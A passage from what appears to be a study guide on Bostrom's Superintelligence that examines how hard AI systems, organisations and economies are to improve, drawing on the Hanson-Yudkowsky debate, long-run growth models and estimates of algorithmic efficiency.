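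Humanity also cannot expect to speed up by reaching the crossover, as a machine might. *Superintelligence 6* compares two imaginary projects that start at a tenth of the world's size and with the same growth rate. One does all its own work, while the other relies mostly on the rest of the world. The self-reliant project reaches infinity much sooner. If everyone contributes in proportion to their size, doubling the self-reliant project doubles the effort that goes into it. Doubling the other project raises the total effort going into it by only 9%, from 1.1 to 1.2 times the world's contribution. A machine that takes over its own research would move from the weaker feedback to the stronger, but humanity already has the stronger feedback because it does all its own work.

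### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Organisations seem better candidates for an intelligence explosion than humanity as a whole, because many of them deliberately try to become more capable. A firm can hire analysts, buy computers and pay for AI research. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* describes corporations as the nearest thing we have to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, although he reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any existing group. A sceptic may ask why no company has had an intelligence explosion if capable systems that improve themselves tend to have one.

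The economist Robin Hanson pressed this question in November 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists being asked to fund a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret and use each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

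Hanson accepts that tools can improve one another in this way, but says that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He thinks no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Of the people he knew of, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. His team then spent years building tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most of them had seen, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked documents that later made up the web. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, yet his tools don't seem to have made his own team radically more productive, even at improving tools.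 He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson doubts that a few more insights would have saved the project. A useful tool also depends on thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. A company cuts itself off from that community if it keeps its tools secret, but sharing them also helps its competitors, so the feedback speeds up the whole industry instead of one firm. *Superintelligence 6* notes that Hanson raised a similar objection in his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, where he doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. His objection is to a local explosion, and it leaves open the possibility that everyone's growth could accelerate together.

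Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools sped up too small a part of the work. If Engelbart expected better text editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their labour went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Writing is mostly thinking of good sentences and arguments, and an editing program doesn't improve the brain that does this. The gain would also come only once. Yudkowsky compares it to a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) optimising its own code. The compiler might become 50% faster, but it wouldn't get any better at finding further optimisations.

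To illustrate how such gains fade, he supposes that a 50% boost leads to a 10% boost and then a 1% boost. Together they make a team 1.67 times as productive. If the outside world has a thousand times as many people, it still has about 600 times the team's capacity.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than the tools of 1950 did, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that most office work doesn't produce better tools, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind without the mouse. Neither had measurements. Demirer and colleagues later found that AI tools raised commits far more than releases, which supports Yudkowsky's point that a tool can transform the visible part of a job and leave most of the rest unchanged. The finding also suggests that forecasters of AI progress could make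 Engelbart's mistake.

### Does the Internet speed up its own improvement?

In the search example from *Superintelligence 6*, a 10% improvement saved Google's employees 0.05% of their time because they spent only 0.5% of their hours searching. Repeating the improvement wouldn't help for long. Even if searches took no time at all, the employees would gain only that 0.5%. In general, if tools speed up a share f of the work of making improvements, the whole process can become at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast:

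| Share of the work that the tools speed up | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.005 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The example counts only the time saved on searches people would have made anyway. A good search engine also leads them to information they would never have looked for in a library, so the true feedback is probably larger, but it would have to be many times larger to matter much.

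Bostrom thinks the Internet's recalcitrance is moderate and likely to rise. The search example doesn't contradict him, because it is about feedback. If a few engineers can easily make searches 10% faster, search has low recalcitrance, even if faster searches hardly help those engineers with their next project. The Internet could therefore improve quickly for as long as people worked hard on it, and still never come close to an intelligence explosion.

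Whether "moderate" is the right grade depends on what we want the Internet to improve. Engineers have made it carry far more data, but this doesn't necessarily make its users collectively wiser. In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined that two-way links and readers' annotations would promote informed criticism on a future network. Yudkowsky says people mostly use the web in other ways, and suggests it would probably work as Drexler hoped if the average user were like Drexler. If the goal is better collective thinking, which is closer to Bostrom's subject, "high" seems a better grade.

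Bostrom's expectation that recalcitrance will rise is easier to accept. Connecting people who were offline brings large gains, but few such gains remain once most people are online. American output per worker grew by only 0.9% a year from 2011 to 2019, when most Americans already had Internet access. This is weak evidence, since productivity statistics leave out many free services and growth also slowed for other reasons.

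### The limits of working through people

Those who expect AI to improve faster than organisations usually reply that organisations consist of people. An employer can train or replace its staff, but it can't redesign their brains. Yudkowsky argues that no software yet written could make an average person as capable as Douglas Engelbart, and that this would probably require rewiring the brain.

People also work at a fixed pace. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier guide from the same reading group, points out that a group can't finish a single piece of work as quickly as a comparable system built for speed. Suppose a research project has 100 steps, each taking a week and depending on the result of the one before. The project will take nearly two years however many people join it. A mind that thought ten times as fast might finish in ten weeks if it didn't have to wait for experiments. The guide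 considers the objection that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but replies that one fast system could try different approaches in turn.

Employees have interests of their own, too. A manager may resist a reform that would shrink her department, just as the owners of the Indian mills were reluctant to let managers make decisions. Even colleagues who want the same thing can hinder one another. Yudkowsky cites the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista. Forty-three people had a say in it, and they debated it for more than a year to produce a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu.

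These are good reasons to expect organisations to improve slowly, whether or not self-improvement is powerful in general. They weaken the inference from firms to machines, but they don't show that a machine would improve quickly. A machine might have other bottlenecks, and Engelbart's case suggests that these are hard to see in advance.

### From foraging to industry

Growth of a few percent a year is slow compared with computers but very fast compared with most of history. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled the total output of the human economy over two million years. He found that three periods of roughly exponential growth, which he calls modes, describe it well. The table gives the results of his preferred model in the May 2000 version of the paper, with the corresponding values of k.

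| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 323,000 years |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | 1,300 years |
| Industry, once fully established | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 9 years |
| World economy in 2000, still changing from farming to industry | – | About 15 years | 22 years |

From the hunting mode to 2000, k fell about 15,000-fold. k depends on both recalcitrance and the share of their capacity that people put into improvement, but a change in that share can't plausibly explain the fall. If people now devote 15% of their capacity to improvement, hunters would have had to devote 0.001%, about half a second of each waking day. Humanity's recalcitrance must therefore have fallen enormously. Part of the reason is that an idea can help everyone who hears of it, so a discovery adds more capacity to a large society than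 to a small one.

Hanson suggests that faster modes of growth didn't come sooner because each was possible only above a certain size, density or level of technology. He calculates that if the next change of mode resembled earlier ones, the economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a December 2000 revision, he shortened this to days and called the evidence weak. It is weak, since there are so few modes to generalise from.

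The forecast for industry has not been very accurate so far. In the preferred model, farming and industry carry equal weight in 2020, so the growth rate should have been halfway between theirs, at about 5.5% a year. The Conference Board estimates that growth averaged 3.3% a year from 2011 to 2019, and it forecast 3.0% for 2025.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) replaces the separate modes with one curve, on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman starts with a world economy of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), he estimates that the growth rate rises in proportion to output to the power of 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate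 by 46%. In the notation of the earlier table of self-improving systems, p is −0.55, so recalcitrance falls by about 32% with each doubling, and output on the curve becomes infinite at a definite date, for which Roodman's median estimate is 2047.

He doesn't expect this to happen, and the curve already overestimates growth, implying about 6.5% in 2019 and more than 8% in 2025. Roodman reports that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than his model predicts, and that nineteenth-century growth was surprisingly fast. The industrial revolution therefore looks more like a break with the past, as Hanson describes it, than a point on a smooth curve.

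Both models also rely on rough data. Nobody measured world output before modern times, so economists infer it mostly from population estimates, assuming that people lived near subsistence. For most of the period, the acceleration was in population growth.

### How population drove the acceleration

Roodman explains that before about 1800, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep mostly led to more people instead of higher living standards. Each additional person might think of something new, and language let others copy it.

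A simple version of this theory shows how powerful the feedback was. Let P be the population and A the level of technology. Land is fixed, so doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. Suppose that output is

**Y = A P^(2/3)**

If population grows until output per person, Y/P, falls to a subsistence level that we can set at 1, then P^(1/3) = A, and so

**P = A³**

Doubling technology lets the same land support eight times as many people. Now put this into Jones's equation for research. If research effort is proportional to population, L rises as A³ and

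**(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(3λ − β)**

up to a constant. Growth accelerates if 3λ is greater than β, so the returns to research effort, r, need only exceed ⅓. For AI research on a fixed stock of computers, r had to exceed 1, because a doubling of efficiency only doubled the research effort. In the farming economy it multiplied the effort by eight.

Ideas could therefore get harder to find while growth sped up, as Roodman also points out. With λ = 1, his exponent of 0.55 corresponds to a β of 1.35 and an r of 0.74.

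In the last century or so, most families have become richer and had fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. As a result, technology no longer multiplied the number of possible inventors as it once had, which removed the strongest part of the feedback.

Richer societies can spend more on research, and the United States has done so. But the share of people who do research can't rise for ever. If American research effort eventually grew only as fast as the population did in the 2010s, an r of 0.29 would give TFP growth of 0.29 × 0.7%, or about 0.2% a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that the theory of reinvestment in technology, together with the fall in birth rates, explains both why growth accelerated for so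 long and why income per person in leading economies has grown steadily over the past 150 years.

### What might happen next

The long record also has a less explosive interpretation. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If a country starts at 100 and gains 1.5 points a year, its growth rate is 1.5% at first but only 0.75% by the time it reaches 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again favour this model and find that it matches professional forecasts better. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who introduced the research equation.)

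If they are right, higher productivity doesn't ordinarily make the next gain larger, and the apparent feedback in modern economies is even weaker than exponential growth would suggest. But Philippon also finds that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In his account, growth still accelerates, but in a few jumps, and we can't tell from the constant gains between them whether another jump is coming.

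Hanson thinks another jump is possible and could be extremely large, but he expects the benefits to spread through the economy as those of farming and industry did. His doubts about UberTool are therefore compatible with his forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks.

Roodman interprets the infinity in his model as a sign of instability. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, a simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration. Falling birth rates have weakened the link between a society's wealth and its number of researchers. Machines that could do research would restore that link, because a richer economy could build more of them.

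## Why might AI be easier to improve than an organisation?

A firm that wants to do twice as much work has to recruit people, train them and get them to cooperate, whereas the owner of a capable AI might need only twice as many computers. This is one of several reasons Bostrom expects AI to be less recalcitrant than organisations once it reaches human level.

Some of Bostrom's reasons concern how good machines could eventually become (pages 59 to 61). A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while the microprocessors of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 120 metres a second, which limits how large a brain can be and still work as a unit, but a computer can fill a warehouse. People can also hold only four or five items in mind at once. These comparisons suggest that machines could eventually far exceed human intelligence,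 but they don't show how much work that would take, which Bostrom treats as a separate question.

Bostrom calls it "a very unsafe assumption" (page 68) that, because the work starts from a higher point, taking AI beyond human level must be harder than reaching it. Developers could improve a human-level system's algorithms, its hardware or its content, by which he means roughly what the system knows. Each of these might have an overhang, a stock of unused resources that the new system could exploit at once.

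### Better algorithms

Bostrom gives three examples of how AI might improve suddenly through better algorithms (pages 69 and 70). In one, programmers have everything they need for human-level AI except a single insight. Once someone has that insight, the AI goes from below human level to far above it without passing through the levels between.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an online essay, calls this "grossly implausible", because human intelligence is so complex and AI research had progressed slowly but steadily for sixty years. One reader objected that the progress had been quite jumpy. Another quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who doubts that key insights work this way. In almost every case he knows of, people either had the insight long before they needed it or began with a weak version and improved it over many years.

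Christiano also argues that a worse version of a technology usually comes before a good one. He considers nuclear weapons the best counterexample, but there were strong reasons for that jump. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A sudden jump in AI would need a comparable reason, and Bostrom doesn't give one in his chapter. The example of a missing insight does little to distinguish AI from organisations, because the insight could equally be about how to run a ministry.

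Christiano therefore expects a gradual takeoff, by which he means that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even doubling in four years would mean growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate.

In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has a specialised subsystem and a general one, and uses whichever gives the better answer. Suppose the specialised subsystem scores 60 on some test and the general one scores 10. A team of constant size raises the general subsystem's score by 10 points a month. The AI's overall score stays at 60 for five months, then rises to 70, 80 and 90 in the next three. The general subsystem was equally easy to improve throughout, but an observer who sees only the overall score will think that recalcitrance was infinite and then suddenly fell.

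This explains how rapid progress could take people by surprise, but it gives no reason to expect rapid progress. If the team had gained 10 points a year instead, the AI would have stayed at the same level for five years and then improved by 10 points a year. The *Critique* likewise objects that Bostrom assumes a fast-improving subsystem without saying why one is likely. Developers could also avoid the surprise by testing the general subsystem separately.

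The remaining example, which Bostrom takes from Yudkowsky, is also about perception. We tend to put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but they might be almost side by side on a scale that included every possible mind. An AI could spend years moving past the level of mice and chimpanzees, seeming stupid throughout, and then cross the whole human range in a month. The *Critique* replies that knowing a distance is short doesn't help us estimate the time needed to cross it. One of its readers pointed out that this is too strong, because any sensible measure of the distance should bear some relation to the time. If an AI took twenty years to get from chimpanzee to village idiot, and the human range were a twentieth as wide as that gap, we might expect the AI to cross the human range in about a year. But nobody has such a scale, and crossing the human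 range is only the beginning of a takeoff.

Bostrom finds it difficult to predict how hard it would be to improve the algorithms of a human-level AI, and he thinks an algorithm overhang is less likely than the other kinds. In an endnote on page 274, he gives a possible example: neural networks, the loosely brain-like programs behind most of today's AI. They needed too much computing power when researchers invented them, so people shelved them until graphics chips made them practical to run.

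### Reading the Internet

Bostrom begins his argument about content with TextRunner, a program from the University of Washington that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages (page 71). He imagines a distant descendant that reads as fast as TextRunner but understands text as well as a ten-year-old child. It thinks much faster than an adult but knows much less, so its overall ability is roughly human. Within weeks it masters everything in the Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent.

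It is unclear why such a system would still have all that reading to do. It must have learned to read somehow, most obviously by reading. If developers had a library that made their program better, they would have used it at every earlier stage, and the program would have absorbed most of the benefit by the time it reached human level. Bostrom does limit his claim to an AI that previously had no access to the material or couldn't digest it. An AI might gain that ability abruptly, but the size of the library doesn't explain why the change would be abrupt.

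The *Critique* adds that the time an AI takes to absorb data matters less than the time its developers take to produce a better AI. Christiano similarly argues that a program may go from useless to excellent in a few days of training (learning from data), but that this is little evidence of how fast takeoff will be, because that depends on how much better the program is than its predecessors.

Even a system that read perfectly would eventually run out of things to read. Benthall emphasises that more data isn't necessarily better data. Even a system that reasons flawlessly could make worse predictions after reading a biased sample of the world. To get better data, it has to interact with the thing it is trying to predict. Benthall thinks this may take more resources as the system improves, though he leaves the recalcitrance of data as "unknown".

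Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models the learning that requires experiments. A researcher tests one hypothesis at a time. With probability β (here a measure of intelligence) the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that a test succeeds is

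**β + (1 − β)r**

(These symbols have nothing to do with the β and r of Jones's equation.) Suppose one hypothesis in a hundred is worth testing. A researcher with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 90.1% of tests and one with a β of 0.1 in 10.9%, so the first makes progress about eight times as fast. However rare good hypotheses become, the advantage can't exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1). The time each test takes limits both researchers' progress. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, but needed 902 when each took a hundred times as long.

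The limit of nine depends on the values of β, which nobody has measured. If human scientists picked the best hypothesis only once in a thousand attempts, the same machine could have a 900-fold advantage. The model also leaves out the possibility that a very intelligent researcher might invent quicker tests or run many at once. Still, the need to test hypotheses does limit progress, more in some fields than in others. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, where a computer can run a test immediately. AI research is mostly digital, so AI may be easier to improve than, say, drugs. But some AI experiments are slow, because training a large model can take months.

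### More machines and more copies

Bostrom thinks that human-level software would be easy to improve with more or faster hardware (pages 72 and 73). More computers can run more copies of the software, and each copy runs faster on a faster computer. He is less sure that more computing power would make a copy think more deeply.

At first, twice as much money would buy twice as many copies of an AI program. If the program ran on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would expand it by a factor of thousands. As computers became scarcer, investors in a competitive market would bid up their price until running one more copy cost about as much as the copy earned. In the longer run, manufacturers would build more chip factories, and custom chips might offer a one-off gain of ten to a hundred times. Hardware recalcitrance could therefore start low, rise as spare computers ran out, and fall again once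 new factories opened.

The *Critique* argues that there would be few spare computers to begin with, because researchers with a promising system would probably expand its hardware as they developed it rather than spend years on modest machines. Bostrom partly concedes this on page 77, where he says the first human-level machine may come from a large project with expensive supercomputers that nobody can cheaply multiply.

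The *Critique* also points out that some calculations are hard to divide among processors. This limits how much faster one copy can run, but people can still run many copies on separate tasks.

Copying an AI program would remove some of the obstacles that kept the Indian mills inefficient. Good practices seldom spread from one mill to another, and they often lapsed when a manager left. A copy of a program has all the original's skills from the start, and it keeps them for as long as somebody keeps the file. Bostrom contrasts this with human reproduction, in which each new person is born helpless and without the parents' knowledge. He also imagines a billion copies pooling their memories every hour, so that each knows whatever any of them has learned (page 61). This would require a common format for storing knowledge.

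### Parts without interests of their own

When employees pursue interests that differ from their employer's, economists call it an agency problem. Bostrom argues on page 79 that an AI could avoid much of the resulting waste because its parts need not have preferences of their own. A group of identical copies with a common goal, which he calls a "copy clan", would have the same advantage. It could grow without the bureaucracy that slows large firms, and rivals would find no disgruntled employees to bribe. (They might steal the software instead, as he admits in an endnote.)

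The argument is good but incomplete, because conflicting interests are only one reason large groups are inefficient. Their members also know different things and have to tell one another what they know. Bostrom notes on page 273 that a larger population of minds would need some coordination to get the full benefit of its size. The *Critique* predicts that even the subsystems of a single AI will need a great deal of trial and error before they work well together.

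Copies may be worse than a varied staff at catching each other's errors. If two people check a report and each independently misses one error in ten, together they will miss only one in a hundred. Two identical copies may miss the same errors, which would make the second check useless. Developers can make this less likely by giving the copies different instructions or using different models, but they then lose some of the uniformity that made coordination easy.

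Bostrom expects the usual inefficiencies to limit an AI project for as long as people run it. Luuk's simulations suggest how much this could matter. In digital research without any approvals, a more intelligent agent (β = 0.9) finished 8.6 times as fast as a less intelligent one (β = 0.1), but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required slow authorisation. The more intelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting took up a larger share of its time.

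### How far could an overhang go?

An AI can gain only once from reading the existing Internet or taking over a stock of idle computers. To estimate roughly how far such gains would carry it, suppose that an AI starts with the ability of one adult and that the abilities of its copies simply add up. Its ability would have to double about 33 times to equal that of eight billion people. A thousandfold expansion of hardware would provide ten doublings, and chips a hundred times as efficient would provide nearly seven more. Together, these are about half the doublings needed. The assumption that abilities add up is crude, since copies of one mind would lack humanity's variety but might think much faster. Even so, the estimate suggests that the AI would also need sustained improvement to complete a takeoff, unless these one-time gains were much larger.

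The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that AI improvement would last long enough to produce a singularity. He argues that rapid growth often slows, and gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. He also cites evidence that good ideas become harder to find, including Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips.

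Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs very strong evidence. This is reasonable, because the prediction requires growth to continue through many doublings. But declining research productivity doesn't rule one out, since chips improved rapidly in spite of it. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, Thorstad also argues that intelligence has historically grown less than proportionally with hardware, so Bostrom can't use Moore's law to show that intelligence would double every 18 months. Whether Thorstad is right depends partly on the scale we use to measure intelligence.

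Thorstad's objection is also much stronger against an intelligence explosion than against the claim that AI is easier to improve than an organisation. He calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, he notes, it would take almost 350 years. A machine could therefore fall well short of his standard for an explosion and still improve about seventeen times as fast as humanity.

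### The arguments after language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have undermined Bostrom's argument about content more than any of his others. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. Early models were trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, but they still made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They took in the text before they gained most of their ability, the reverse of the order Bostrom imagined.

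Little of the overhang in public text can be left for a future model that trains on the same sources. Private records and the results of new experiments remain, but these are harder to obtain, as we would expect from Benthall's argument. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a model can produce some of its own training data without waiting for anything in the physical world. It can attempt thousands of problems, a computer can check the answers, and developers can use the successful attempts for further training.

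The argument about hardware has also weakened, but less. Leading developers already train their models on very large numbers of specialised chips, so they can't expand a thousandfold for a small sum, and they already have some of the gain from custom chips. However, the *Critique* overlooks the overhang that training creates. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the same chips can then run many copies.

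No organisation can add hundreds of thousands of staff as soon as it has trained one employee, but an AI developer may be able to do something similar by running many copies of a newly trained model. As a rule of thumb, training a model on a word takes about three times as much computation as having it read or write one. If developers train a model on 10 trillion words in 100 days, the same machines could then process about 300 billion words a day. That equals the output of three million people, if each person reads, writes and thinks 100,000 words a day. Machines usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, but even a tenth of that output would equal 300,000 people. The copies would not be 300,000 independent experts, and the developer would have to take the machines away from training its next model or serving customers.

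Bostrom's point about copying has held up best. A company can make one model available to millions of people at once, and every copy has the same skills. Copies don't yet share experience the way he imagined. What a model works out in one conversation normally stays there unless somebody saves it where other copies can find it or uses it to train a later model. Developers can pass on written notes immediately, but training takes longer and can damage the model's other skills.

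The history of language models also fits Christiano's expectation that worse versions come first. Each generation had weaker predecessors that people already found useful. The models surpassed most people at some tasks while still failing at others that most people find easy, so their progress can't be drawn as a single arrow passing the village idiot and then Einstein. There may still be a missing insight, but progress so far has not depended on one.

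Coordination remains the least tested of Bostrom's mechanisms. Developers can now have one copy of a model divide up a project and others carry out the parts. The copies have no careers to protect, but they can misinterpret instructions, repeat one another's work or build on one another's mistakes. They also usually work inside human organisations, where people can become the bottleneck, as reviewers did at the software company He and colleagues studied. To find out whether copies avoid the inefficiencies of a large organisation, researchers would have to compare a big group of them with a human team on a long project, and let the copies make the decisions as well as do the work.

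## How hard have AI systems been to improve so far?

AI systems have improved quickly, but companies have also put far more computing power, money and staff into them. To judge how recalcitrant AI has been, we have to separate the improvement from the effort. Researchers usually start with gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computation it takes each year to train a system of a given ability. Recent estimates of the yearly reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold.

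### Better software and bigger computers

Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become too easy within a few years, which makes old models hard to compare with new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model's predicted score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60, and its successor GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 points a year.

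To find out how much of this came from better software, Ho and colleagues use the equation

**C = k log F + b**

where C is a model's capability, F is the computation that went into training it, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The constant k is the gain in capability from extra computation alone (it is unrelated to the k of earlier sections). To estimate it, they needed models that differed in size but shared the same recipe. They found them in three generations of Meta's Llama models, four models from each, and these gave an average k of 0.168. Ten times the computation therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

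**e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6**

The other 0.25 points or so of yearly improvement presumably came from larger training runs. That would require training computation to have grown by a factor of e^(0.253/0.168), or about 4.5, each year. On these figures, software accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes an even split between software and computation.

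The sixfold figure depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. The yearly saving is fourfold with the k of the Llama 2 models alone (0.20) and twentyfold with that of Llama 3.1 (0.12). Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50, where 1 would mean that software had not improved at all.

They also find that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 points a year instead of 0.35. This is weaker evidence of a change than it looks, because their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when they tested it on artificial data that had none.

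Staff and spending are harder to trace than computation. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson guess in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people research AI software, few of them working on the most advanced systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put the research staff of the leading companies in the thousands in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They also say that these companies are investing a larger share of American national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

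### Why the estimates of efficiency differ

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, has published a much higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training computation that had produced a model at each of a series of capability levels. From 2023 to 2025 this minimum fell about sixtyfold a year on a weighted average of the levels, and sixteenfold at the median level.

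The average is so much higher than the median because the yearly saving varies enormously between capability levels. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it at about twofold at one level and thirty-thousandfold at another. The extreme case starts with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that took an enormous amount of computation. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less, but AI research had not become ten times as efficient in that week. Errors also tend to push the estimate up, because the method selects the model that used the least computation at each level, and a model may be selected only because somebody underestimated its computation.

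One reader objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and another wasteful model, but withdrew the objection after removing them lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at sixteenfold. The reader and MIRI's author then forecast how much the cheapest model at one high level would improve over the next year. MIRI's author expected a twentyfold saving and the reader about thirteenfold, so they disagreed less about the speed of progress than about the method.

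However, MIRI's figure measures catching up with existing models. Once a powerful model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. DistilBERT kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities using 3% of the computation, excluding the computation used to train the earlier model. Like the Indian mills, a developer who distils a model adopts something that already works, which is much easier than improving the best model in the world.

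The best-known lower estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, so it misses later improvements such as training models to reason through a problem before answering. It also assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given time. An Epoch AI writer who worked on the paper reports a criticism that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

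Eth and Davidson consider the threefold figure conservative. They note that the cost of running a model of a given ability halves about every four months, though this is partly because of cheaper hardware and competition. They therefore assume a rate between the two, with efficiency doubling every six months.

| Source | What the figure measures | Yearly saving in computation | Range | Doubling time of efficiency, in months |
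|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 7.6 |
| Forethought | Judgement on training and running models | 4-fold | – | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 4.6 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement on all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 3.6 |
| MIRI | Catching up, median level | 16-fold | – | 3 |
| MIRI | Judgement on catching up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 2.8 |

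### Savings that depend on scale

Even if we measured efficiency accurately, we might not learn how productive researchers have been. Epoch AI points out that some inventions save little computation in a small model and much more in a large one. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In one set of experiments, it cut the computation needed 6.3-fold in a small training run and 26-fold in a run thirty times as large. If the trend continued up to the size of recent models, the saving would exceed 20,000-fold. This extrapolates very far, since those models use millions of times as much computation as the experiments did.

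If this is roughly right, much of the measured progress since the transformer came from using larger computers, which increased the benefit of an old idea. Crediting all of that progress to recent research would underestimate recalcitrance. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds that other inventions also helped more at larger scales, and that some had little effect on small models or made them worse.

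Better data may explain much of the rest. Companies have replaced raw web pages with text they filtered or generated for training, and Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Better data is a real improvement in software, but counts of AI researchers seldom include the people who prepare it, which makes the researchers seem more productive than they are.

### Estimating r for a chess program

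Researchers estimate r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, by fitting Jones's equation to records of efficiency and effort.

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish. They measured effort by the number of tests that its developers ran each day on changes to the program. To measure efficiency, they converted its Elo rating into an equivalent gain in computing speed. A rise of E points is worth a factor of e^(E/143), so about 99 points are worth a doubling. From 2013 to 2024 efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing one by the other gives

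**r = 0.55 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 2.4**

When they fitted the whole equation to the day-by-day record, they got a λ of 0.392 and a β of 0.476, and so

**r = 0.392 ÷ 0.476 ≈ 0.82**

Dividing efficiency growth by testing growth gives a reliable estimate of r only once both rates are steady, and according to the fitted values, Stockfish's were not. With an r of 0.82, testing that grows by 23% a year can support efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year would therefore be temporary, the result of improvements that were still easy to find. The fitted values also imply that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31%, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by 28%. The standard error of r is 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

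### Other software

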